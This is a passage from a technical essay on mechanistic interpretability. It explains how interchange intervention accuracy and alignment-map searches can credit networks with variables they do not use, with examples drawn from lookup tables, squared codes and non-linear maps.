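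Such a list is itself a lookup table, and the team argues that it is the only description of pure memorisation. If so, a high-level model has no simpler graph of variables to contain. Any neuron in any network can be described this way if the set of inputs is finite. In a network that generalises, some neurons also have a shorter description, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left".

The sum of the first two digits is a useful summary of them whether or not the network uses it, because pairs with the same sum have the same row of answers in the table. If every answer is replaced with a random number from 0 to 27, the rows for (4, 5) and (3, 6) no longer match, and almost certainly no two of the 100 rows do. No two pairs can then be treated as the same value, so a variable with 19 values can't score 100% at L. Only the digit pair itself, or a relabelling of it, can. Both networks look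 up answers in the same way at the same site, and only the stored answers differ. The 100% for the sum therefore comes from the regularity of addition and isn't evidence that the network discovered that regularity.

Much real recall falls between these cases. Most English plurals just add an "s", but exceptions such as "children" have to be memorised. Even recalling an athlete's sport is not pure memorisation, since the last part of the name gives some hint of the sport. The Google DeepMind team thinks it is reasonable to look for variables behind such rules of thumb, but expects the exceptions to remain a lookup table.

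### Swapping one digit

Since the table network and the adding network store different things at L, we can test for x alone. With the same base and source, swapping x should turn (1, 3, 5) into (4, 3, 5) and give 12. This is possible in the table network because L identifies the digit pair. We read the code as (1, 3), replace the 1 with the source's 4, and write the code for (4, 3).

In the adding network it is impossible. The digit pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) leave the same state at L, but after the swap they should give different answers. Suppose the source's sum can arise from m digit pairs and the base's sum from n. Knowing only the two sums, we can do no better than guess the source's x plus the base's y, and the best guess is right with probability 1/max(m, n). The two sums occur together with probability mn/10,000, so no operation on this site can score higher than

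$$\sum \frac{mn}{10{,}000}\cdot\frac{1}{\max(m,n)} = \sum \frac{\min(m,n)}{10{,}000} = \frac{1{,}330}{10{,}000} = 13.3\%,$$

where the sum runs over all combinations of a source sum and a base sum. The do-nothing score for x is 10%, so the adding network stays close to its baseline while the table network can reach 100%. The second search in the 2023 experiments, for an object or a word inside the directions that DAS had already found, was a test of this kind.

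A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. The table network has a separate unit for each of the 100 digit pairs, so no rotation of those units can turn the codes for (1, 3) and (4, 5) into the code for (4, 3) and do the same for every other combination. A researcher who tried only rotations might therefore wrongly conclude that L had lost x. If L instead had ten units for x and ten for y, copying the ten x units would be enough.

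The test also doesn't detect memorisation. One network could keep both digits at L and add all three properly later, while another could look up x + y in a table of 100 entries before L and pass on only the result. Telling these networks apart takes a second test, on digit pairs that were not in their training data.

| How the network works | IIA for x + y | Highest possible IIA for x alone | Answers for new digit pairs |
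|---|---|---|---|
| Adds x and y before L | 100% | 13.3% | Right |
| Looks up x + y before L | 100% | 13.3% | Mostly wrong |
| Keeps both digits at L and adds later | 100% | 100% | Right |
| Keeps both digits at L and looks up the answer later | 100% | 100% | Mostly wrong |

### Tables with missing entries

A network trained on all 1,000 inputs has no new digit pairs to fail on. We can detect memorisation when the table is missing entries. Suppose the network has stored a random 80% of the entries and answers wrongly on the rest. If we draw base and source from all 1,000 inputs, each hybrid input is equally likely. The network has stored 80% of them, so IIA is 80%, the same as its accuracy.

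Researchers rarely draw pairs that way. Li and colleagues begin their procedure by keeping only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and *MIB* filters its pairs in the same way. In our example, this means drawing both base and source from the stored 80%. In 10% of these pairs the third digits match, so the hybrid is the source itself, which the network has stored. In another 0.9% the third digits differ but the digit pairs match, so the hybrid is the base. In the remaining 89.1% the hybrid is a third input, and the chance that the network has stored it is 80%. This gives

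$$\mathrm{IIA} \approx 0.109 + 0.891 \times 0.8 = 0.822,$$

or about 82%. Filtering has raised the score by only two points, but it has also raised the network's accuracy on the inputs in the test to 100%. A reader would see a network that is always right and an explanation that holds for 82% of swaps. That looks like a good but incomplete account of an adding network.

The gap can disappear. Suppose the network has stored every entry for 80 of the 100 digit pairs and none for the other 20. Its accuracy is again 80%. But after filtering, the source always has a stored digit pair, and the table has an entry for that pair with every third digit, so every swap succeeds. A third filter, which also drops base-source pairs whose hybrid input the network gets wrong, would give 100% for any table.

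| Missing entries | IIA on all pairs | Base and source answered correctly | Hybrid input answered correctly too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| All those for 20 digit pairs | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers who filter should therefore also report the accuracy before filtering and the share of inputs that the filter removed.

An IIA of 82% isn't enough to show that a network uses a table either, because an adding network with a fault could get the same score. The pattern of failures is more informative. Li and colleagues test each pair of inputs by swapping in both directions, and count the pair as a success only if both swaps work. If a network had stored a random 80% of the table's entries, about 68% of pairs would pass. Li and colleagues then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass, and train a classifier to predict which unseen inputs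 belong to the group. In their logic task the classifier succeeded, because membership depended on whether A and B were both true. A carrying fault in an adding network would make membership predictable in a similar way. If the gaps in a table are random, no classifier given only the digits should beat guessing, because whether one entry is missing is unrelated to whether another is.

One could also make the high-level model fit perfectly by rewriting it as "add the digits, except on these 200 inputs". Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network with a single such exception. Strictly speaking, the network implements the amended algorithm, but the simple algorithm may still explain it better, with the exception treated as an error. This is plausible for one exception in 1,000. If there are 200 exceptions that follow no rule, the amended algorithm has to list them, which makes it partly a lookup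 table.

### When the alignment map memorises

The search for an alignment map can also memorise, even in a network that has memorised nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives a clear example from the nested equality task. It tests the hypothesis that the network stores only the first object, which scored about 50% in the original work. A flexible non-linear map trained on 1,000 base-source pairs reached an IIA of over 99% on those same pairs. With 1.28 million training pairs, it never got above 55%, even on the pairs it trained on. The map could probably fit 1,000 yes-no answers one by one, but not a million. The 99% result would look like near-perfect support for the hypothesis if it were reported alone.

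Researchers guard against this by holding out data, but how well that works depends on what they hold out. Suppose we search for S1 in an adding network and hold out a random 20% of the million base-source pairs. Each input still occurs in about 1,600 of the training pairs, so a map that has memorised something about every input will do well on the test. Holding out 200 of the 1,000 inputs is better, but the other 800 almost certainly include all 100 digit pairs, so a map that has memorised how the network encodes each digit pair would still pass.

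A split by value removes some digit pairs from the search completely. If the search includes (3, 6) and (2, 7) but not (4, 5), the map is fitted to examples of the sum 9 but never to that pair. A map that uses a direction along which the network's state grows with the sum should still work on (4, 5), but one that recognises digit pairs individually has no basis for handling it. We could make the test stricter by leaving out every digit pair with a sum of 9.

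Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that a variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to locate it, and that the risk grows as search methods become more powerful. For language models, splitting the data by prompt template also tests the map on prompts worded differently from those used in the search. In a task that asks whether a price lies between two numbers, the search might use prices in Canadian dollars and the test prices in Turkish lira. Feucht and colleagues went further by moving directions found on questions about months into ordinary addition prompts.

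None of these splits would reveal that the table network at the start of this section memorises. Swapping all of L involves no learned map, so there is nothing to overfit. Holding out data from the search tests only the map, so testing the network requires inputs it wasn't trained on.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares two ways of splitting data into training and test sets. The task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The hypothesised variable is whether the giver is the first or second person named. The network is Pythia with 410 million parameters, in a trained version and a version with random weights that can't do the task. In the main experiments, no sentence occurred in both the training and test data, but the same names could. With that split, a non-linear map reached a perfect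 IIA on the random network. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they found no alignment on the random network, even with complex maps. On the trained network, the non-linear map still reached a perfect IIA and a linear one did reasonably well.

The random network's perfect score therefore depended on familiar names. A network with random weights still gives each name its own pattern of activations, and the map had probably learned, name by name, which change to the state would produce the right answer. It could then reuse those changes when the test sentences were new but the names were not.

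## The squaring shortcut: a site that stores a different quantity

The lookup table's site had 100 codes for the sum's 19 values, so it carried more detail than the sum. A site can also get an IIA of 100% when it carries less information than the variable it is supposed to hold, or the same information in another form. Squaring gives a simple example of each. The two arithmetic networks below are hand-built illustrations, not trained networks.

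### A difference that has lost its sign

Suppose a network receives two digits, a and b, and outputs (a − b)². The natural high-level model computes the difference D = a − b and then squares it. The network instead computes a² − 2ab + b², without ever computing D. The site holds only this result, which later layers pass on to the output.

If the base is (2, 5) and the source is (7, 3), D is 4 on the source, so the high-level model predicts 16. The site holds 16 on the source, and copying it makes the network output 16. The same happens for all 10,000 base-source pairs, so IIA for a − b is 100%, compared with a do-nothing score of 12.4%. Adding a third digit c, to make the task (a − b)² + c, wouldn't reveal that the site stores the square instead of the difference. The swap would have to combine the source's square with the base's c, and it would still always succeed.

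The site stores (a − b)², however, not a − b. The difference has 19 possible values, from −9 to 9, while the site has only ten states: 0, 1, 4 and so on up to 81. The inputs (7, 3) and (3, 7) produce the same state, so nothing that reads the site can recover which digit was larger. Strict causal abstraction rules out the hypothesis that the site stores a − b, because Geiger, Harding and Icard require a map from the site's states that reaches every value of the variable, and ten states can't cover 19 values. IIA doesn't detect the violation because differences of 4 and −4 lead to the same output.

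To detect the missing sign, we need an output that depends on it. Suppose the network also reports whether a is greater than b, and computes that answer without using the site. The high-level model now predicts "16, yes" for the swap above, but the network gives "16, no" because the base still has a = 2 and b = 5. If a pair counts as a success only when both outputs match the high-level model's predictions, IIA falls to 50.5%, which is the chance that base and source have the same yes-no answer. A site that held the signed difference and supplied both outputs would still score 100%.

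A failure on the extra output doesn't prove that the site lacks the sign, because the yes-no answer might come from somewhere else. A small network also has to be retrained before it can give a second answer, and retraining may change what the site stores. We can ask a language model a different question about the same two numbers without retraining it.

A task can also fail to reveal that a site has lost the size of a difference and kept only its sign. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses DAS and IIA to argue that models represent the numerical difference between two quantities. The answer in its task depends on the sign of that difference, so a site that stored only the square would fail. But a site that stored only the sign would pass when both quantities have the same unit, because the size of the difference doesn't affect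 which is larger. Size matters when the units differ, as with 3 kilometres and 500 metres.

### A square that loses nothing

The network that adds three digits could store (x + y)² at its site instead of x + y. The later layers would then take the square root and add z. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the swap copies 81 into the base's run. The later layers turn it into 9, add 5 and output 14, as the hypothesis predicts.

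Because x + y is never negative, each of the 19 sums has its own square and no information is lost. No interchange intervention can detect this kind of recoding. Write $f$ for the recoding, here squaring, and $f^{-1}$ for the step in the later layers that undoes it:

$$N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b) = f^{-1}\big(f(x_s+y_s)\big) + z_b = x_s + y_s + z_b$$

Any one-to-one recoding of the sum scores 100% if the later layers undo it. The site could store cubes instead of squares, or an arbitrary shuffle of the sums. There are 19!, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, ways to assign 19 codes to 19 sums, and testing more pairs doesn't narrow them down. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a change of basis at a hidden variable, matched by a change in the functions around it, gives another causal model equally faithful to the network's behaviour.

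Saying that the site holds x + y does not seem to be an error. A network has to encode the sum somehow, and the label needn't mean that some activation equals 9 when the sum is 9. The squared sum is a legitimate code for the sum, although the squared difference is not a code for the difference. The label becomes misleading when a reader takes it to imply something about the code, for example that the state for 6 lies halfway between the states for 2 and 10.

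### Writing in a midpoint

We can test that implication by writing in a value that no input produces. The squared-sum network stores sums of 2 and 10 as 4 and 100, so we write in their midpoint, 52. The later layers take the square root and get about 7.2. With z = 5, the network outputs about 12.2, while a network that stored the plain sum would output 11.

| What the site stores | Codes for 2 and 10 | Halfway | Sum read back |
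|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 2 and 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Its square | 4 and 100 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Its natural logarithm | 0.69 and 2.30 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Any code that is a fixed multiple of the sum plus a constant also gives 6. A reading above 6 suggests that the codes spread out as the sum grows, and one below 6 suggests that they bunch together. But the test assumes that the later layers can handle a value such as 52. If they work only with the 19 codes they have received before, the output may be nonsense. That would show that the network has no continuous scale, but not which code it uses.

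Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested intermediate states in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and averaged its internal states for each possible answer. They then moved the state from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps. Along a straight line, the model's preferred answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. Along a curve fitted through the averages, the answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order. Swaps between real inputs would not have shown that the straight path fails, because they don't test the states in between.

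A midpoint can also have the expected value for one quantity but not for another. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the internal states correspond to bell-shaped distributions over numbers. Steering in a straight line from the state for a mean of 300 towards the state for 700 brought the mean to 500 but made the spread too large. If the test had measured only the mean, the scale would have looked even.

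Researchers disagree about one recoding question, whether language models store numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a compressed scale similar to a logarithm, while other researchers have used probes to argue for a linear one. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between internal states for numbers, durations and lengths. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer. Cacioli thinks the two views are compatible, because a logarithmic curve is close enough to straight over short ranges for a linear probe to work.

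An IIA score couldn't settle the dispute, because a swap copies the code whichever scale it is on. The distances alone don't show what the network uses either. In the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, pushing the state along the direction for magnitude affected comparisons only 1.2 times as much as pushing it along random directions. In early layers, where the pattern was weakest, the ratio was 4.1.

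### A circuit that never compares the second pair

A recoding can also mix two variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on the nested equality task, with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Write eq(p, q) for a gate that outputs 1 if p and q are equal and 0 otherwise, which engineers call XNOR. The high-level model M computes both equalities and compares them:

$$B_1 = \mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2),\quad B_2 = \mathrm{eq}(A_3, A_4),\quad C = \mathrm{eq}(B_1, B_2)$$

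The rival circuit M\* has a unit that computes the first equality, $D_1 = \mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2)$. A second unit, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. So M\* has no unit for the second equality, and no other unit uses $D_1$.

M\* can nevertheless be translated into M. Anyone who knows the first equality and the final answer can work out the second equality, so the translation is

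$$B_1 = D_1,\quad B_2 = \mathrm{eq}(D_1, D_2)$$

and it reverses with $D_2 = \mathrm{eq}(B_1, B_2)$. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source. In the base the first pair matches and the second doesn't. In the source it is the other way round. The answer to both is 0. Swapping in the source's first equality should leave two pairs that both differ, so M predicts 1.

In M\*, the values of $(D_1, D_2)$ are (1, 0) for the base and (0, 0) for the source. Copying $D_1$ alone changes nothing, because no other unit reads it. The translated swap proceeds in three steps:

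1. Translate both states into values of $(B_1, B_2)$. The base becomes (1, 0) and the source becomes (0, 1).
2. Replace the base's $B_1$ with the source's, which gives (0, 0).
3. Translate back. $D_1$ becomes 0, and $D_2$ becomes eq(0, 0) = 1.

The circuit then outputs 1, as predicted. With random inputs, copying $D_1$ gets an IIA of 50% for the first equality, the same as doing nothing, while the translated swap gets 100% for both equalities. But in the example, $D_2$ was 0 in both runs, so the 1 came from the translation, and M\* only copied it to the output.

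Holding $B_1$ fixed for every input requires stranger interventions. To fix it at 1, we set $D_1$ to 1 and replace the function inside $D_2$ with eq($A_3$, $A_4$), so that it ignores the first pair. To fix it at 0, we set $D_1$ to 0 and make $D_2$ compute the opposite of eq($A_3$, $A_4$). (The paper gives the replacements for 1 as the ones for 0, apparently by mistake.) If $B_2$ is already fixed, $D_2$ has to become a constant instead. An ordinary intervention only overwrites a value, but these also change the function a unit computes, and the new function depends on which other interventions are in force.

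Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that M\* implements M if we allow such translations, and they respond the same way to a much more general result about flexible alignment maps. Whether M is a good explanation of M\* is a separate question, as it was for the lookup table. They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If the child solves the task as M does, we can expect success when arrows replace the faces, because the child only needs to judge whether the arrows match and can reuse the final comparison. If the child solves it as M\* does, the child makes no separate judgement of the second pair that could be replaced, so we have no such reason to expect success.

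A search restricted to rotations wouldn't find this translation, because the translation requires eq($D_1$, $D_2$), which no linear map can compute from the two values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues needed only a rotation to find the two equalities in the trained networks they studied, so this example doesn't undermine their result. It does show that a wider class of maps would allow translations like this one.

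### The wrong cause and the wrong formula

The choice of inputs can also hide a mistake about causes. Suppose a network has two inputs that are always equal in the data. One hidden unit copies the first input and passes it to the output. A second hidden unit copies the second input but has no connection to the output. The high-level model has one input variable, a hidden variable that copies it, and an output that copies the hidden variable.

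A hypothesis can match the high-level input to the network's second input, and the high-level hidden variable to the hidden unit that copies the first. The network then agrees with the high-level model on every ordinary run and every swap at the hidden unit, so the hypothesis passes even though it is wrong about which input is the cause. If the first input were ever 1 and the second 0, the hypothesis would predict 0 but the network would output 1.

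Swapping the second input alone exposes the mistake, because the output doesn't change. But that swap creates combinations such as (0, 1) that never occur in the data, so a researcher who allows only realistic combinations can't use it. One could instead restrict the hypothesis to cases where the inputs are equal. Its predictions would then all be correct, but its explanation would still be wrong. Prompt templates can create the same problem in language models, for example when a name always occurs twice and only one occurrence affects the answer.

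Two formulas can agree on all the test data in the same way. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, studied a related method. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, then measures how much the network's average error changes. They built a program that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁, and tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ > x₁. The error after the replacements was 0 for both this hypothesis and the correct one, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

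The two formulas always agree for positive numbers, but not for 2 and −3, since 2 is greater than −3 but 1/2 is not less than −1/3. A more detailed hypothesis with separate variables for x₀ and x₁ would still pass, because a reciprocal is a one-to-one code for a digit, just as the square is for a non-negative sum. An input range that includes both signs would distinguish the two formulas.

Scheurer and colleagues also found that causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that makes wrong predictions if the replacements improve some answers and worsen others by the same amount. In one test, the program returned the first of two bits, and the hypothesis claimed that it returned the second. The correct label was 1 when the bits differed, so each bit matched the label only half the time, and the average error stayed about the same. IIA largely avoids this failure because it compares outputs pair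 by pair, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

### How many explanations fit one network

These examples were built to have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines how common this is in trained networks, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

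In one of their two searches, the researchers started from the algorithm. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler logic gates and tried every assignment of the intermediate gates to groups of neurons. Excluding assignments that only restrict a larger one, they found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The search covered only two of the 56 such algorithms of the permitted depth.

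They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections from the network and kept the 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each remaining neuron. The subnetworks had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each. These readings didn't have to pass a swap test, so only the 159 assignments are direct evidence against IIA.

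As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 8 to 3,700 for the search that uses IIA, and from 38 to 910,000 for the other search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment that passed. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but adding more than four gates made no clear further difference.

XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, and each intermediate gate has only two values. A wrong assignment therefore has few chances to fail, so part of this ambiguity is probably due to the task. A variable with 19 values and a million base-source pairs would be a stricter test, but it still wouldn't rule out one-to-one recodings, which pass on every pair.

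Something similar happens in language models, at least for the question of where a variable is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three models with one to two billion parameters. The questions took two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first-step answer (Simba in this example) to the final answer (Scar).

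Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each switch the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the results. A researcher who found only one of the two subsets would have run a successful causal experiment without seeing any sign of the other.

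*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. One is that the data are too limited to choose between explanations, which can be remedied by restricting the explanations allowed. The other is that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, which calls for better-targeted interventions. Limiting the maps to rotations, which excludes the translation from M\* to M, is a remedy of the first kind. The extra output and the midpoint test are closer to the second, although they distinguish between descriptions of a single mechanism rather than between several mechanisms.

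### When the code matters for control

A researcher may only want to control the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that, on a pragmatic view, several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and manipulate the output. The code makes no difference if we control the network by copying states from real inputs. We can give the squared-sum network any sum from 0 to 18 this way without knowing that it stores squares. In the squared-difference network, even losing the sign is harmless if the square is the only output anyone cares about.

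Storing the square instead of the sum causes errors once we write in our own values. To make the squared-sum network act as if the first two digits added up to 25, we have to write 625 into the site. If we write 25, the later layers will act as if the sum were 5. Adding a fixed amount also has uneven effects. Adding 9 to the site raises a sum of 0 to 3, but raises a sum of 4 only to 5. Many steering methods add a fixed vector to the internal state, on the assumption that it has roughly the same effect whatever the starting value.

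How a model encodes a value also matters when we move that value from one setting to another. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave additions and subtractions to a version of Gemma 4, either as text or as pictures of the same text. They ran DAS separately for each combination of operation and format, and swaps made the model write the complete target number in 69% to 86% of cases. Because the runs were separate, these scores don't show whether the model represents a number such as 52 the same way for text and pictures.

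To find out, they used the directions learned on text for swaps between pictures, and vice versa. With the same operation, this recovered only 53.2% of the effect, on a scale where random directions score 0% and the setting's own directions score 100%. They then took the change between two numbers in one format, rotated and rescaled it, and applied it in the other. This raised recovery to 91.4%, compared with 71.8% for rotation alone. Rescaling helped because the same change in number moves the internal state only about two-thirds as far for pictures as for text.

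## An alignment map that acts as encoder and decoder

The circuit M\* gave the right answer after a swap only because the translation had already computed that answer and written it into the unit that feeds the output. An alignment map with enough freedom can do the same for almost any hypothesis. It first acts as an encoder, reading the input off the internal state and computing whatever the high-level model needs. It then acts as a decoder, writing back a state that makes the network give the predicted answer. IIA can therefore reach 100% even if the network computes none of the variables in the hypothesis.

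### Swapping the whole state

The crudest case needs no map at all. Suppose the site is the network's entire state at a point that every path from input to output passes through. Copying it from the source removes every trace of the base, so the network gives the source's own answer:

$$N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b) = N(s)$$

When the whole state is swapped and the variable alone determines the high-level model's output, both the network and the high-level model give the source's answer, so IIA equals the network's accuracy. In the network that outputs (a − b)², replacing both input digits with the source's scores 100% for the difference a − b, although the network has not yet computed anything from them. The whole-state swap in *MIB* reached 100% for the letter of the right answer for the same reason.

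Copying the whole state from the source fails when the prediction combines the variable with something from the base. In nested equality, swapping the first equality should give an answer based on the source's first pair and the base's second pair. Copying the whole state also copies the source's second pair, so the output matches the prediction only when the second pairs of base and source have the same relation, which is half the time. With a non-linear alignment map, however, even these variables can get trivially high scores.

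### A network that only counts

As an illustration, a hand-built network receives four bits, counts the ones, and outputs 1 if the count is even. This solves nested equality because (a₁ = a₂) and (a₃ = a₄) have the same truth value exactly when the number of ones is even. The network never compares two bits. The site holds a copy of all four, and the later layers count the ones.

We test the hypothesis that the site holds the first equality, e = eq(a₁, a₂). The alignment map re-expresses the state (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) as (e, a₁, a₃, a₄). This loses nothing, because a₂ can be recovered as eq(e, a₁), so the map is invertible as required. With (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, the swap goes as follows:

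1. Encode both states. The base becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), which happens to look the same as before, and the source becomes (0, 0, 0, 0).
2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (0, 1, 1, 0).
3. Decode. Since eq(0, 1) = 0, the second bit becomes 0, and the map writes the state that belongs to the input (1, 0, 1, 0).

The network outputs 0 on both the base and the source. After the swap, it counts two ones and outputs 1, as the high-level model predicts, so the swap looks like a convincing success.

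In every swap, the map builds an ordinary input with the source's first equality and the base's other bits, and the network runs on that input. Over all 256 base-source pairs, each of the 16 inputs comes up 16 times, so IIA equals the network's accuracy on the task. A network that got 12 of the 16 inputs right would score 75%. We could measure that accuracy without any swaps, and it gives no information about the steps between input and answer.

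Swaps also produced hybrid inputs in the lookup-table example, but the network itself kept the first two digits separate from the third. Here the alignment map separates and compares the bits. It can do this just as well for rival algorithms that also solve the task, such as comparing the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth, or the first with the fourth and the second with the third. The table shows the same base and source inputs under each hypothesis.

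| Variable tested | Value in the source | Input whose state the map writes | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = a₂ | 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ = a₃ | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ = a₄ | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All three variables score 100% at the same site, in a network that uses none of them.

### Any algorithm, any network

The four-bit map only writes states that belong to real inputs, so it can't make a network do better than it does on those inputs. A map may also write states that no input produces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses this extra freedom to prove a general theorem. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. Some alignment map then makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

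- One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that makes the network give it, without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
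- The network answers every input correctly.

Most of these assumptions are mild. The paper proves that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if their weights are random and one ignores rounding. The third can fail in a language model whose vocabulary is large compared with its internal state, though earlier work found that such models can nearly always produce every token.

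The proof builds the map layer by layer. At a layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables, it goes roughly like this:

1. Give every state that can occur before the swap its own code number, and make each coordinate on its own identify the state. There are enough numbers to do this, because one can list the states but not the real numbers.
2. Swap a coordinate. The result is a combination that no ordinary run produces. It still identifies the source in one coordinate and the base in the others, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer.
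3. Find an unused internal state that makes the network give this answer. One always exists, because a tiny change to a state leaves the answer the same. Each answer therefore has a whole region of states, and the states already in use can't fill it.
4. Define the map so that the swapped combination decodes to the unused state.

In the four-bit example, suppose every coordinate of the base has the code 7 and every coordinate of the source has the code 3. Swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 7, 7, 7). The map's entry for that combination is a state that makes the network output 1, and whoever built the map chose that entry by running the algorithm beforehand. To match a rival algorithm, they would change the map's entries and leave the network as it is.

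The fifth assumption covers the case where base and source are the same input. The swap then changes nothing, so it succeeds only if the network already gives the right output. No map can therefore perfectly align a network that gets any input wrong, but one can come very close. Suppose a network gets only 8 of the 16 four-bit inputs right. In 240 of the 256 pairs the two inputs differ, and a map of this kind can make all of those swaps succeed. Half of the remaining 16 succeed because the network already gets those inputs right, so IIA can reach 248/256, or 96.9%, in a network that does no better than guessing. With 1,000 inputs, such a map would fall short of 100% by at most 0.1 percentage points.

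*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions does not determine where the detailed model represents each variable. That also requires assigning each variable its own block of the detailed model. The theorem does assign each variable its own coordinate, but the coordinates come from an unrestricted map, so the assignment gives little information about where the variable is represented.

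The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a search will find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the construction as extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every state. The construction also doesn't guarantee a smooth map, and gradient descent can only find smooth ones. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether trained maps behave like the constructed one.

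### Trained maps on small networks

The researchers compared three classes of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search adds neurons to the site one at a time. The second class is the rotations used in DAS. The third is the RevNet, a reversible neural network whose layers can be undone exactly. A RevNet layer splits the state into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and computes

$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u').$$

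The inverse subtracts $G(u')$ from $v'$ to recover $v$, then subtracts $F(v)$ from $u'$ to recover $u$. This works for any functions $F$ and $G$, including small neural networks. Adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible.

On nested equality, the RevNet scored close to 100% in all three layers of a trained network, whereas rotations score lower in deeper layers. The drop therefore depends on the class of map, and we can't take it to show where the network merges the equalities into an answer. The most complex maps also got an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for doing nothing, on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. As training went on, simpler maps began to reach high scores as well.

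Random networks are an extreme case, and a defender of non-linear maps could object that nobody would try to explain one. A second experiment used networks that do the task using an algorithm the researchers had chosen. The input is six objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair matches. One algorithm, "And-Or-And", checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and returns yes if either condition holds. The other, "And-Or", checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, and returns yes if both conditions hold. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

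The researchers trained each network to implement one algorithm. They chose neurons in the second layer for the two variables and adjusted the network's weights until swapping those neurons' values had the predicted effects. Then they froze the network and tested both algorithms at that layer. Half the swaps should change the answer, so swaps that had no effect would score about 50%.

| Algorithm built in | Class of map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
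|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or rotation | about 100% | about 75% |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | about 100% | nearly the same |
| And-Or | Identity or rotation | about 100% | about 65% |
| And-Or | RevNet | 100% | 100% |

Rotations picked out the algorithm that the researchers had put in, but the RevNet did not. The network can be said to hold the other algorithm's variables in a non-linear form only in a sense that also applies to any network that still carries enough information about the six objects, including one that has only copied its input.

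One hypothesised model, which stores only the first object, stayed near 50% accuracy with all three classes of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. The RevNet could memorise the training pairs when there were few enough, as the section on lookup tables described, so the researchers suspected that it lacked the capacity for the full task. To check that the network being analysed hadn't lost the object, they ran 1.28 million random inputs through it and found no two identical states in any of ten repeats.

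However, the network had pushed together states that the task didn't require it to distinguish. The closest pair of inputs that agreed on both equalities was about 0.085 apart, and the closest pair that didn't was 0.16 apart, a ratio of about two. In the third layer, the corresponding distances between states were 0.0003 and 0.015, a ratio of about 45. Information about the individual objects remains there only as tiny differences, which a map would have to magnify greatly.

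So a non-linear search can still reject a hypothesis, but the result depends on the size of the map as well as on the network. The first-object model might have passed too with a larger RevNet. A score near 50% therefore means that this map couldn't align the variable with the network's activations, which is a weaker claim than saying the network doesn't use the variable.

### Language models with random weights

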